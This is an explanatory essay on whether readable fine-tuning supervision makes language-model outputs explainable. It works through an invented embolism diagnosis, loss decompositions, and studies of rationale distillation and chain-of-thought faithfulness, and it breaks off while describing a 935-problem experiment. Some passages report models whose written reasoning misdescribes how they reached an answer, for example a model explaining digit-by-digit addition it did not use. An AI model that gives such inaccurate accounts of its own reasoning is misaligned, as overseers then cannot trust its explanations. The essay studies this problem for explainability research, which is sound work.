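# Transparent training supervision and the explainability of model outputs

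## The record of training and the reasons for an answer

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one small unit at a time, what comes next. Developers usually train one on a huge body of general text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a particular job. Sometimes those examples include reasoning that people can read, such as a specialist's grounds for a diagnosis or a stronger model's worked solution. The examples, labels, written reasons and rewards used in fine-tuning are together called supervision. Explainability research studies why a model produced a particular output, which readable supervision does not necessarily reveal.

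Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on 10,000 patient histories, each with a diagnosis and a paragraph in which a specialist gives the reasons for it. A new patient, a 58-year-old woman, is short of breath. The model writes that she has a swollen calf and a fast pulse and recently took a ten-hour flight, that a clot in the leg can travel to the lung, and that she therefore probably has a pulmonary embolism (a clot blocking an artery in the lung). Its explanation reads much like the specialists' own. The hospital still has all 10,000 records, and someone could read every one. What would that reader learn about this woman's diagnosis?

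They would learn a lot about how the specialists think and something about the habits the model is likely to have picked up. Whether they would learn why the model wrote "pulmonary embolism" for this patient depends on how fine-tuning uses the records.

### What fine-tuning does with the records

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, typically billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In supervised fine-tuning, a training program gives the model a patient history and computes the probability the model assigns to each next word of the specialist's text. It then adjusts the parameters to make the specialist's words slightly more probable, and repeats this across all the records. Nobody writes diagnostic rules into the model. After training, the model runs without the records, and only their combined effect on the parameters remains.

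In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts. A fixed rule, a second model or a person scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring text more probable. When the scores come from people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the steps that improved recent chat models. A reward rule can be easy to read, such as one point for the right diagnosis and none for a wrong one, but it specifies only which outputs score well, not how the model arrives at them.

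*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

Some notation helps to keep the pieces apart. Each training record is a triple $(x, r, y)$, where $x$ is the patient history, $r$ the specialist's rationale and $y$ the diagnosis. Call the whole set $D$. Training starts from some initial parameters $\theta_0$ and a random seed $s$, which settles things like the order of the records, and it yields

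$$\theta = \mathrm{Train}(D, \theta_0, s).$$

At inference, when the hospital uses the model, $\theta$ stays fixed. The model receives a new history $x^*$ and generates a chain of thought $c$ (its reasoning text) and an answer $\hat{y}$.

The rationale $r$ and the chain $c$ can look almost identical, but they answer different questions. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) takes explanation data to be a person's answer to "Why does data point x have label y?" Here that question is about the patient, and it can't be about the fine-tuned model, which did not exist when the specialist wrote $r$. The hospital would like to read $c$ as an explanation of why the model's parameters, given this history, produced this diagnosis.

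### Two counterfactual questions

"Why does the model behave this way?" and "Why did it give this answer here?" require different experiments to settle, though they sound like general and specific versions of the same question.

To find out why the model behaves as it does, you can change the training data $D$ by leaving out the records from one ward or rewriting the rationales, then retrain and see whether the diagnoses shift across many patients. To find out why it gave this particular answer, you keep the parameters $\theta$ fixed, change a line in the woman's history or an intermediate value in the computation, and see whether the model still answers "pulmonary embolism."

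Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same distinction between asking why a model did something on a given input and asking why it developed the behaviour. They consider the first question useful for purposes such as product assurance and compliance, but scientifically limited. In biology, Niko Tinbergen made a similar distinction in 1963 when he separated four questions about animal behaviour, including which mechanism in the animal causes it and how it develops over the animal's life. Knowing how a young bird learned its song, for example, does not tell you which neurons are active when it sings. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies Tinbergen's scheme to AI.

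Another paper titled *Position* (2026), which treats explainable AI as a branch of causal inference, gives a method for explaining a single decision. The method is to infer the background conditions that fit the observed input and output, then trace the causal paths from input to output through the model's intermediate variables. It takes the model's equations as given and doesn't use information about where they came from.

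In the hospital example, suppose the woman's history contains the line "D-dimer requested". D-dimer is a blood test that doctors order when they already suspect a clot, so across the 10,000 histories the request tends to go with the diagnosis. The specialists never cite it, because ordering a test is no evidence about a patient's lungs, but fine-tuning may still have tied the phrase to the diagnosis. This can be checked by deleting only that line and running the model again. If the answer changes to pneumonia, the request mattered, regardless of the reasons the model gave. A careful reader of the records could have spotted the danger by counting how often the phrase and the diagnosis occur together, but that count couldn't show whether the phrase made the difference for this patient.

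The records also don't determine a unique model. Biderman and colleagues collect evidence that findings can change with the random seed, and that different runs can settle into different internal mechanisms. So the hospital could train twice on the same $D$ and get two models that both diagnose an embolism here, one relying on the calf and the other on the test request. Since the records are the same in both cases, nobody could tell from them which of the two a given model relies on.

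Training-time interpretability studies how data, objectives and the course of training produce a model's habits, while inference-time interpretability studies what a particular output depended on, with the parameters held fixed. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) illustrates the difference with fraud detection. One can ask which factors led the system to flag a particular transaction, or how it came to give weight to features that look unimportant. Training-time work can help developers predict how future models will behave and prevent bad habits from forming. Inference-time work can show that an answer depended on a specific line of the input.

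Experiments on induction heads show why questions about training and questions about the finished model need different tests. Induction heads are small components that help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text, they raise the probability of "B" when "A" appears again. According to the survey by Barez and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues found that these heads formed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, just as the models got much better at learning from context. Removing a head from the finished model shows that the model now needs it, but not that the head's formation produced the ability. To test that, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the mechanism could form within a single layer. One-layer models then acquired the ability, which they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

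Training data attribution concerns both the training data and individual answers, because it estimates how particular training examples changed a particular output. Even a correct attribution can leave the reason for an answer unclear. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that wrongly labels a lion a non-carnivore, with a training picture of a tiger as the influential example. The picture alone doesn't show which property of the tiger influenced the classification.

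Readable training data is also different from a readable model. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) sorts systems by when states that humans can understand become available. A decision tree has them before inference, so anyone can follow the branches and work out the answer for any patient. An ordinary language model has readable text only at the input and output of each step of computation, and the paper places the chain of thought there too. The hospital's 10,000 records belong to neither category because they are the data used to build the tree, whose branches compute the answer.

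### Plausible, correct, valid, used, faithful

People praise a paragraph of reasons in several ways that are easy to confuse. It is *plausible* if it convinces a reader. It is *factually correct* if its statements are true, for example that the calf is swollen and that clots travel. It is *valid* if each step, including the answer, follows from the problem and the earlier steps. It is *causally used* if changing it would change the answer. It is *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced the answer.

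The woman's paragraph is plausible, factually correct and valid by the standards of clinical inference, but it is unfaithful if the test request drove the diagnosis. Whether the model used the paragraph is a separate question. If the model would have answered "embolism" with the paragraph deleted, the paragraph had no effect on the diagnosis. Alternatively, the phrase "D-dimer requested" may have made a paragraph about clots more likely, and the answer may then have followed from the paragraph, so that editing it to describe pneumonia would change the diagnosis. In that case the model used its stated reasons, but they omit what prompted them. If a model instead wrote, "The note mentions a D-dimer request, and such notes usually end in embolism," that explanation might be faithful, but no doctor would accept it as grounds for a diagnosis.

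*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four requirements for a faithful account: the steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the account must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. It doesn't require a report of every internal operation. The soundness requirement fits poorly with the others, as the paper partly concedes, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would have to include the bad reasoning. It seems better to treat soundness as a separate property. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to calling a chain unfaithful just because it omits a hint that affected the answer. They argue that some loss is unavoidable when a computation spread across a whole network is turned into a linear account, and they found that an omitted hint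 can still affect the answer through the chain. This is a fair warning against treating every omission as a fabrication, but it doesn't excuse the hospital's paragraph, because a doctor who knew about the test request would rightly give the diagnosis less weight.

The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness became common largely through Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. One of their examples, a component that learned to write textual explanations from ones written by people, closely resembles the hospital's model. They write that plausibility dominates in this case and "there is no faithfulness guarantee". They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, as when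 a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with its stated reasons, and wrongly believes that those reasons produced the prediction.

They also argue that human judgement should play no part in grading faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matches the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply faithfulness labels to train on. If the hospital's specialists approved every rationale in the records and every paragraph the model later wrote, they would therefore have measured only plausibility.

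An explanation can improve doctors' decisions without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of the input as its supposed reasons. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a randomised experiment with radiologists, covering 2,020 assessments of patient cases. Chain-of-thought explanations raised accuracy by 12.2% over no model support and by 7.2% over a bare diagnosis from the model. That is a good reason to show radiologists the chain, but the chain could be helpful medical writing and still misdescribe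 the model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats utility as a third quality, separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

If people can't judge faithfulness by reading, what can researchers test? Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the existing tests, without endorsing them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
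- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

Each gives a way to show that an explanation is unfaithful. Under the second, for instance, two nearly identical patients with the same diagnosis should not get different reasons. The first seems doubtful because the hospital's two training runs could produce models that agree on every patient tested but reach their answers differently. Jacovi and Goldberg also think the all-or-nothing standard can't be met, since any explanation is an approximation and a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

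### The argument from readable records

With those terms in place, the hospital's reasoning can be spelled out:

1. The hospital can read every record $(x, r, y)$, and the rationales $r$ are good grounds for the diagnoses $y$.
2. Fine-tuning on these records produced a model whose chains resemble the rationales and whose answers are often right.
3. So the model reaches its answers by the kind of reasoning found in the rationales.
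4. When the model writes a chain $c$ with an answer $\hat{y}$, the chain describes how it reached that answer.
5. So the records, together with the chain, explain why the model gave $\hat{y}$ for $x^*$.

The hospital can check the first two premises with the records and a test set. A good test score does not establish premise 3, which is an inference from what the model writes to how it computes, or premise 4, which is an inference in the opposite direction.

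There is a case that transparent training supervision helps make a model's outputs explainable. In *Rationalization for Explainable NLP*, Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) trace the use of rationales to a 2007 study that added annotators' reasons to a text classifier's training data to make it more accurate. They argue that rationales make a model "inherently explainable" even when developers want only better performance. In *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, Sim and Chen (2025) call the study of a model's reasoning behaviour "equivalent to explainable AI" in their context.

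A model that has learned from reasons does give an auditor more to examine. Reviewers can spot a rationale that infers illness from a patient's insurance status, which a bare label would have hidden. If a chain of reasoning states the wrong pulse, a nurse can check it. When the chain comes before the answer, the model uses it as input in computing the answer, so the chain can at least affect the result. The survey by Barez and colleagues also offers some encouraging evidence on premise 4, citing work in which targeted training made models' reports about themselves more accurate.

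Jacovi and Goldberg would answer that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs verification like any other. The training procedure gives little reason to presume it. Supervised fine-tuning makes the specialist's words more probable, and the model can achieve this by any internal route, including a shortcut that relies on the test request. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the matching point about premise 4. The usual evaluation of a chain of thought checks the answer, not whether the model's description of itself is accurate. Readers assume the description is accurate because the text is fluent.

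Barez and colleagues describe how Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation of 36 + 59. Part of it resembled a lookup table, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model produced an explanation of adding digit by digit and carrying the one, which left out the lookup. One likely source of that explanation is text in which people describe addition this way. If so, the training data accounts rather well for the explanation, but much less well for how the model computed the sum.

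Researchers rely on chains of thought regardless. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the chain being a true account of the model's computation. They also checked the 35 medical papers by hand and found that 14 did this. Researchers make such claims even without special supervision. *Bridging Perception and Reasoning* presents HevaDx, a system for diagnosing and treating malformed blood vessels, and claims that clinicians can verify its reasoning through explicit chains. Its developers deliberately did not fine-tune the language model that writes those chains.

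One published system, KAMELEON, closely resembles the invented hospital example. It predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be back in hospital within 30 days of discharge. Datta, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model for Multimodal Electronic Health Record–Based Risk Prediction*. They fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters to write a prediction together with its reasoning, using 10,031 hospital visits, about 4% of which led to readmission. They write that the rationale improves "reliability and interpretability over naive classification".

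On its own, the language model predicted readmission barely better than chance. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen readmitted patient above a randomly chosen patient who was not readmitted, was 0.506, where chance gives 0.5. Datta and colleagues also convert each paragraph of the model's reasoning into 384 numbers and pass them to a conventional classifier, together with the model's prediction and structured data such as laboratory results. This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.844 and caught 77% of readmissions. When it was retrained without the reasoning text, its AUROC fell to 0.699 and it caught 6%. Removing the language model's prediction as well lowered the AUROC only slightly, to 0.691. The paragraphs therefore seem to carry information about patients that the language model's own predictions made little use of, which is odd if the paragraphs are supposed to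 be the grounds for those predictions.

This experiment answers a question about training by showing that, across patients, a classifier built with the text does better than one built without it. It doesn't show that any one patient's risk score rested on the reasons in that patient's paragraph, and a classifier that receives 384 numbers does not process an argument. The two sample outputs for readmission also give reason for doubt, because one lists a complex medication regimen among the signs of lower risk while the other treats a complex regimen as a sign of higher risk. Each paragraph reads well enough by itself, but Datta and colleagues report no test of whether either one describes how the model reached its prediction.

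## What a rationale does in the training loss

The hospital's argument assumes that fine-tuning transfers the specialists' way of reasoning to the model (premise 3). Fine-tuning works by lowering a single number, the loss, so the rationales can affect the model's diagnoses only through that number. The formula for the loss is simple.

### Sixty tokens of reasons and one of answer

Say the model learns to write the specialist's rationale and then the diagnosis. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Putting on the Thinking Hats*, a survey of such fine-tuning, call this order the most widely adopted. For one record, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole target. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, give the same expression for distillation, where a small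 student model learns from text that a teacher model wrote. The chain rule of probability splits it in two:

$$-\log p(r, y \mid x) = -\log p(r \mid x) \; - \; \log p(y \mid x, r).$$

The first term is large when the specialist's words are improbable given the patient history. It is a sum over tokens (words or pieces of words) and does not depend on whether the rationale supports the diagnosis. The second term is large when the diagnosis is improbable given the history and the specialist's rationale together, but it does not specify which of the two the diagnosis should rest on. In training, the $r$ in the second term is always the specialist's text, whereas at inference the model has to use its own chain $c$ instead.

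The two terms differ greatly in size. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, and a token the model gives probability 0.37 adds 1.0 nat to the loss. Suppose a rationale has 60 tokens at 1.0 nat each and the diagnosis is one token at 0.3 nats (probability 0.74). The diagnosis then supplies about 0.5% of the total loss of 60.3 nats.

In real rationales, the loss is spread less evenly than that. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) plots the loss on each token after fine-tuning on long chains of reasoning. Most tokens have a low loss and a few have a high one, mainly where the reasoning changes direction. If the 60 tokens averaged 0.2 nats, the diagnosis would supply about 2.4% of the loss. Longer reasoning lowers this share. *Balanced Thinking* (Perek, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset whose reasoning is on average 150 times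 as long as its answers, and warns that a wrong answer may barely affect the loss. A token's share of the loss is only a rough guide to its influence, though, because training updates the parameters using the gradient (how the loss changes as each parameter changes), and the contributions of different tokens to the gradient can reinforce or cancel one another.

Equal weight for every token is the default because, as *VCORE* (2025) points out, it gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient for the whole population of such documents. That is the right target for someone who wants more documents like the specialists' own, but the hospital mostly cares about the last word of each document.

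Several training methods therefore change the loss weights. Perek and colleagues average the loss separately over the reasoning and the answer, so that the length of each doesn't affect how much it counts. They keep the answer's weight at 1.0 and lower the reasoning's weight from 1.0 to 0.5 during training. With the numbers above, the answer would supply about 23% of the loss at the start and 38% at the end. On a science question set, this raised one vision-language model's score from 80.2% to 82.6% and another's only from 85.8% to 85.9%.

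In *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025) first trained on everything, then continued with a loss on the answer tokens alone, keeping the reasoning as context. They also tried the answer-only loss from the start. This raised accuracy in four of five models, but one of them followed the required layout on only 59% of school mathematics problems, compared with 99.8% under the ordinary loss.

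*LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026) uses a cruder method, mixing in label-only records, which have no rationale. A student trained only on 778 rationales scored 0.375 on the main test. A student trained on two copies of each rationale plus 2,400 label-only records scored 0.767, though the extra data may account for some of the improvement. A control model trained on 8,000 label-only records scored 0.868.

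All of these put more weight on getting the answer right, but none determines whether the answer should come from the history or from the rationale.

### Two models with the same loss

The hospital could end up with one of two models. Model A computes the diagnosis from the patient history, and the rationale has no effect on it. Model B computes the diagnosis from the rationale alone. Both assign the same probabilities to the specialists' words, so their first terms match. Both also give the right diagnosis a probability of 0.95 on each of the 10,000 records, so the second term is $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$ nats for both. Their losses are therefore equal on every record, whatever the weights on the two terms.

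The tie arises because history and rationale always point to the same diagnosis in the training data. Model A gives the right diagnosis with probability $g(x)$, and model B with probability $h(r)$. For every pair $(x, r)$ in the records, $g(x) = h(r) = 0.95$. Any blend $\lambda g(x) + (1-\lambda)h(r)$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 also gives 0.95, so models that depend on the rationale to different degrees have the same loss. In statistical terms, the data do not identify $\lambda$, and another 10,000 records of the same kind wouldn't help.

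The models can be told apart by keeping the woman's history, replacing the rationale with one that argues for pneumonia, and letting each model fill in the diagnosis. Model A still answers "pulmonary embolism", while model B switches to pneumonia.

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) deliberately created such a tie between two parts of an image instead of between history and rationale. Their five-by-five-pixel images fall into two classes. In one class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three top-middle pixels all differ in colour. In the other, neither condition holds. A network can therefore classify every image by either rule. Theirs consistently learned the corner rule across random restarts, so training does not necessarily choose at random between rules that tie in the loss. Something about the network or the optimisation favoured the corners,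 and nobody could have discovered this from the images alone.

A model that ignores the rationale should come closest to matching the loss of one that uses it when the answer is easy to get from the input. If a problem needs a long calculation and the rationale contains the result, a model that uses the rationale will have the lower loss, and training will favour it. In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) worry about the opposite case, in which a statistical shortcut from question to answer lets a student model ignore its own rationale.

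In measurements, actual models fall somewhere between A and B. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) reports that the answers of models with fewer than 20 billion parameters often depended little on their chains, and that the dependence was stronger in models already trained on instructions or chains. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), distillation on rationales lowered the probability that a medical model gave its eventual answer before writing any chain, from 0.75 to 0.64 on four-option questions. So this kind of training seems to move models towards B, but not very far.

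Wang and colleagues changed the loss to break the tie between models A and B. They had the teacher write a rationale for a wrong answer, then trained the student to produce that answer when given the rationale, with a loss on the answer tokens only. Model A gives a wrong answer a probability of at most 0.05, so its loss on each such record would be at least 3 nats, while model B's would still be about 0.05. After this training, the students' rationales were more useful to a second model for predicting the students' answers. Wang and colleagues call this faithfulness, though strictly it measures how well the rationale and answer agree. Accuracy stayed about the same. *Causal Consistency Regularization* (2025) makes a smaller edit to the chain, such as swapping a plus for a minus, and trains for a changed answer.

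Even a perfect model B could still have written its paragraph about clots because of the D-dimer request.

### Putting the answer first

If the diagnosis comes before the rationale in the training target, the loss becomes

$$-\log p(y \mid x) \; - \; \log p(r \mid x, y).$$

A language model computes each token from the ones before it, so when the diagnosis comes before the explanation, no edit to the explanation can change the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues avoid this format for that reason. The rationales can still matter in training, since learning to predict them changes the parameters that later produce the diagnosis.

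An explanation that did not help cause an answer may still describe the cause correctly. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) looked for signs of this in a 220-million-parameter T5 model fine-tuned to write a label and then an explanation. They used two datasets of commonsense questions and one of sentence pairs, all with human-written explanations.

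In one test, Wiegreffe and colleagues added random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. Asked what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, the model kept answering "have fun", with a sensible explanation, up to a noise variance of 15. At 20, both the answer and the explanation failed. Across whole datasets, the two also tended to fail at similar noise levels. The other test used gradients to find the input words that mattered most for the label. When the researchers masked those words and retrained the model, the explanations worsened more than after random masking. Words that mattered for the explanation also mattered for the label.

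They present both properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and concede that a large model could learn the two tasks without relying on shared information. The noise test looks especially weak. At a variance of 20 the model repeated fragments of the question, and noise that strong would probably ruin any two outputs of the same network, related or not. The masking test is more specific, but the main words of a question are likely to affect almost anything a model writes about it.

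Later work has moved from looking for an association to training models to describe themselves accurately. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the correlation between a model's predictions of influence and the measured influence from near zero to over 0.66. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) builds its training explanations around the input word that most influenced the model's own prediction. Both papers take their supervision from measurements of the model itself, which the hospital's specialists could not have supplied.

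### Shuffled rationales

In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) fine-tuned three small students (GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B) on three sets of multiple-choice questions, with rationales from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. In all nine combinations of student and dataset, students trained with the rationale before the label did better than those trained on labels alone, and students trained with the rationale after the label did better still. For GPT-2 on commonsense questions, accuracy was 63.1% with labels alone, 67.2% with the rationale first and 70.9% with the label first.

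They then shuffled the words of each rationale. When the rationale came after the label, shuffling lowered accuracy by three points at most, and accuracy stayed above the label-only result every time. Fifteen words per rationale, picked by a gradient method from an average of about 36 tokens, worked about as well as the full text. Words that merely resembled the label gave almost no benefit. The students evidently benefited from the vocabulary that links question to answer, even when the words didn't form an argument.

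Shuffling rationales that came before the label sharply reduced accuracy, with GPT-2 dropping from 67.2% to 34.6% on the commonsense questions. On the dataset with only two options, all three students scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so many of their outputs probably contained no usable answer. The two-term loss may explain this, because at inference these students had to write a scrambled rationale before giving the label. The drop therefore may not show that rationale-first students need coherent reasoning.

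One of the sample rationales complicates the comparison. The teacher was given the correct label and asked whether a nerd or a bodybuilder is likely to pitch a baseball faster. Its rationale began with "The answer is B because". A student trained to write this rationale before its answer has to choose B at the fourth word. That choice falls inside $-\log p(r \mid x)$, the term meant to cover the reasons, and the final answer token is a copy. Changing the early B to A might well change the final answer too, and the student would then pass a test of whether its answer depends on its chain, although it chose the answer before giving its reasons. A hospital can at least search its records for rationales that open this way.

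Wadhwa and colleagues used short questions and small models. Chen, Zhou and colleagues note that a model that gives the label first can't break a hard problem into parts beforehand, so the advantage of putting the label first may not hold for long calculations. In medicine, Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, also found that order mattered. Rationales that hurt dementia prediction when placed before the label did not hurt it when placed after. The general benefit of distilling rationales looks less certain than it did in 2024. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that, in most configurations, distillation lowered newer student models' accuracy on mathematics problems below the starting point.

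### Separate tasks and highlighted words

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, took the rationale out of the answer's sequence altogether. Each input appears in training with one of two prefixes. After one the model learns to write the label, and after the other the rationale. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}},$$

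where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the rationales. On four benchmarks, a 220-million-parameter T5 gained between 1 and 6 points over training on labels alone. The largest gain was on a hard set of sentence pairs, from 43.6% to 49.6%, where a single sequence of rationale and label gave 43.5%.

At inference such a model can give its answer without writing a rationale. Hsieh and colleagues count this as an advantage because it saves computation, but it is a drawback for explanation. Anyone who wants reasons has to run the model again with the other prefix, and that run does not receive the answer from the first. The second run could therefore give reasons for pneumonia when the first answered embolism. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, criticise the weak connection between the two tasks and add a loss term that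 brings their outputs closer together. This raised accuracy on arithmetic word problems from 65.5% to 68.0%. The outputs may agree more often, but the answer still cannot depend on the explanation.

People can also mark the parts of an input that should or should not count. If the model merely learns to output the highlights alongside its answer, they have no more effect on the answer than Hsieh's rationales do. (Extract-then-predict models are different, because they pass only the selected words to the part that predicts.) Ross and colleagues instead use the marks to constrain how the answer responds to the input. Set $A_{nd} = 1$ where an annotator judges feature $d$ of example $n$ irrelevant, and 0 elsewhere. Leaving out a standard penalty on large parameters, their loss is

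$$-\sum_n \log p(y_n \mid x_n) \; + \; \lambda \sum_{n,d} \Big( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log p(k \mid x_n) \Big)^2 ,$$

where $k$ runs over the possible answers. The derivative measures how much the predicted log-probabilities move when the feature changes slightly, so the second term penalises sensitivity to anything an annotator has ruled out. No explanation is generated at inference for the answer to depend on. The supervision acts on the link between input and answer, which is the link that the two-term loss leaves open.

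Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network scored 55%, compared with 96% on digits without patches. Marking the patches as irrelevant brought accuracy back to about the level for digits without patches.

The hospital could do the same with the phrase "D-dimer requested" if somebody already suspected the phrase. If nobody does, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of models, each penalised for using the features that mattered most to the earlier ones, and letting an expert choose among them. On the coloured pixels, the second model found the top-middle rule, and the third did no better than guessing because no rule was left. However, the penalty covers only slight changes to the input, and the derivative can be close to zero when a model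 is very confident. A small derivative therefore doesn't guarantee that the diagnosis would stay the same if someone deleted the phrase from the clinical text.

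## Rationales written with the answer already known

The hospital's specialists probably knew each diagnosis when they wrote their reasons, perhaps from a scan that is not in the patient history. The model has to write its reasons before anyone knows the diagnosis. The loss does not account for this difference, because its rationale term measures only how probable the specialist's words are given the history.

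### How developers make rationale datasets

Few rationale datasets record someone's thinking as it happened. Often a person or model sees the input with its correct label and writes an explanation of the label. Alternatively, a model attempts each problem unaided, and the developers keep only the attempts that reach the right answer.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) combined the two methods. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write a rationale and an answer for every question in a training set. They kept the rationales that led to the right answer. For each question the model got wrong, they added the right answer to the prompt as a hint and asked again, which they call rationalization. They then fine-tuned the original model on everything they had kept and repeated the loop with the improved model. The hint never appears in the training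 record, which looks "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint".

A model that trains only on its own successes learns nothing from the problems it can't solve, and rationalization is meant to fix this. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions, rationalization raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%, while fine-tuning on answers alone gave 60.0%. On school mathematics it made little difference, raising accuracy from 10.1% to 10.7%.

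Some rationales that end in the right answer don't argue for it. One question asks what small thing happened to a singer whose foot caught on a wire. GPT-J wrote that the answer must be something that would cause the singer to stumble, and concluded "stumble". In experiments where some training prompts kept their hints, the model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, then gave the hinted answer, "train station". Guessing gets a five-option question right 20% of the time and a yes-or-no question right 50% of the time, so a filter that checks only the answer lets through a lot of bad reasoning.

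A rationale $r$ written without seeing the label $y$ is a sample from $p(r \mid x)$, while one written with the label is a sample from $p(r \mid x, y)$. A deployed model can only sample from $p(r \mid x)$, because the hospital has the woman's history $x^*$ but not her diagnosis.

The correctness filter brings in the label too, but less directly. If a model writes $r$ with probability $p(r \mid x)$ and then gives the right answer with probability $p(y \mid x, r)$, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the rationales that survive the filter:

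$$p(r \mid x, \hat{y} = y) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, r)}{p(y \mid x)}.$$

The filter makes successful rationales more common, but the model wrote every one of them without seeing the answer. With a hint, the model can write text that it would almost never write unaided, such as an opening line that gives the solution to a hard equation.

### What a perfect student would learn

Suppose that among patients with histories like the woman's, 70% turn out to have an embolism and 30% pneumonia. Specialists who know the outcome write about clots for the embolism patients and about infection for the pneumonia patients. The model sees only the history, so the lowest loss it can reach on the rationales comes from matching the mixture:

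$$p^*(r \mid x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\; p(r \mid x, y).$$

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a version of this for a teacher model that is given a reference solution and a student that isn't. The best student matches the teacher's average behaviour over all the solutions the teacher could have been given. *DemoPSD* (2026) points out that a larger student can't close the remaining gap, because the missing information isn't in its input.

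The ideal student therefore writes about clots 70% of the time and about infection 30% of the time, in effect drawing a diagnosis at random and then arguing for it. Each paragraph sounds as sure as the specialists' own, so a reader can see the uncertainty only by generating several paragraphs for the same patient. Drawing at random is also less accurate than always answering "embolism", because it is right for only 58% of these patients ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$) instead of 70%.

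Seeing the solution makes the teacher better at solving the problem. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits*, a student with 1.7 billion parameters recovered from the start of its own failed attempts 37% of the time, while a teacher with the reference solution recovered from the same points 77% of the time. But seeing the solution can also make a model worse at teaching. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), a model that reasons at length teaches a copy of itself to answer without doing so. On held-out problems, teachers that saw only the problem raised the students' accuracy by 16 to 23 points, while teachers that also saw the solution raised it by 6 to 11. A review of this kind of training, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), accordingly ranks a teacher's extra information as riskier the more it presupposes the solution.

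### The same 935 problems, with and without the answer

*STaR* can't show how much harm a hint does, because its hinted rationales came from harder questions than its unaided ones. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed that difference in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the same mathematics problems under two prompts. One prompt showed only the problem, while the other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only rationales that ended in the correct answer, and used the 935 problems for which both prompts had produced one. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of rationales, with identical settings.

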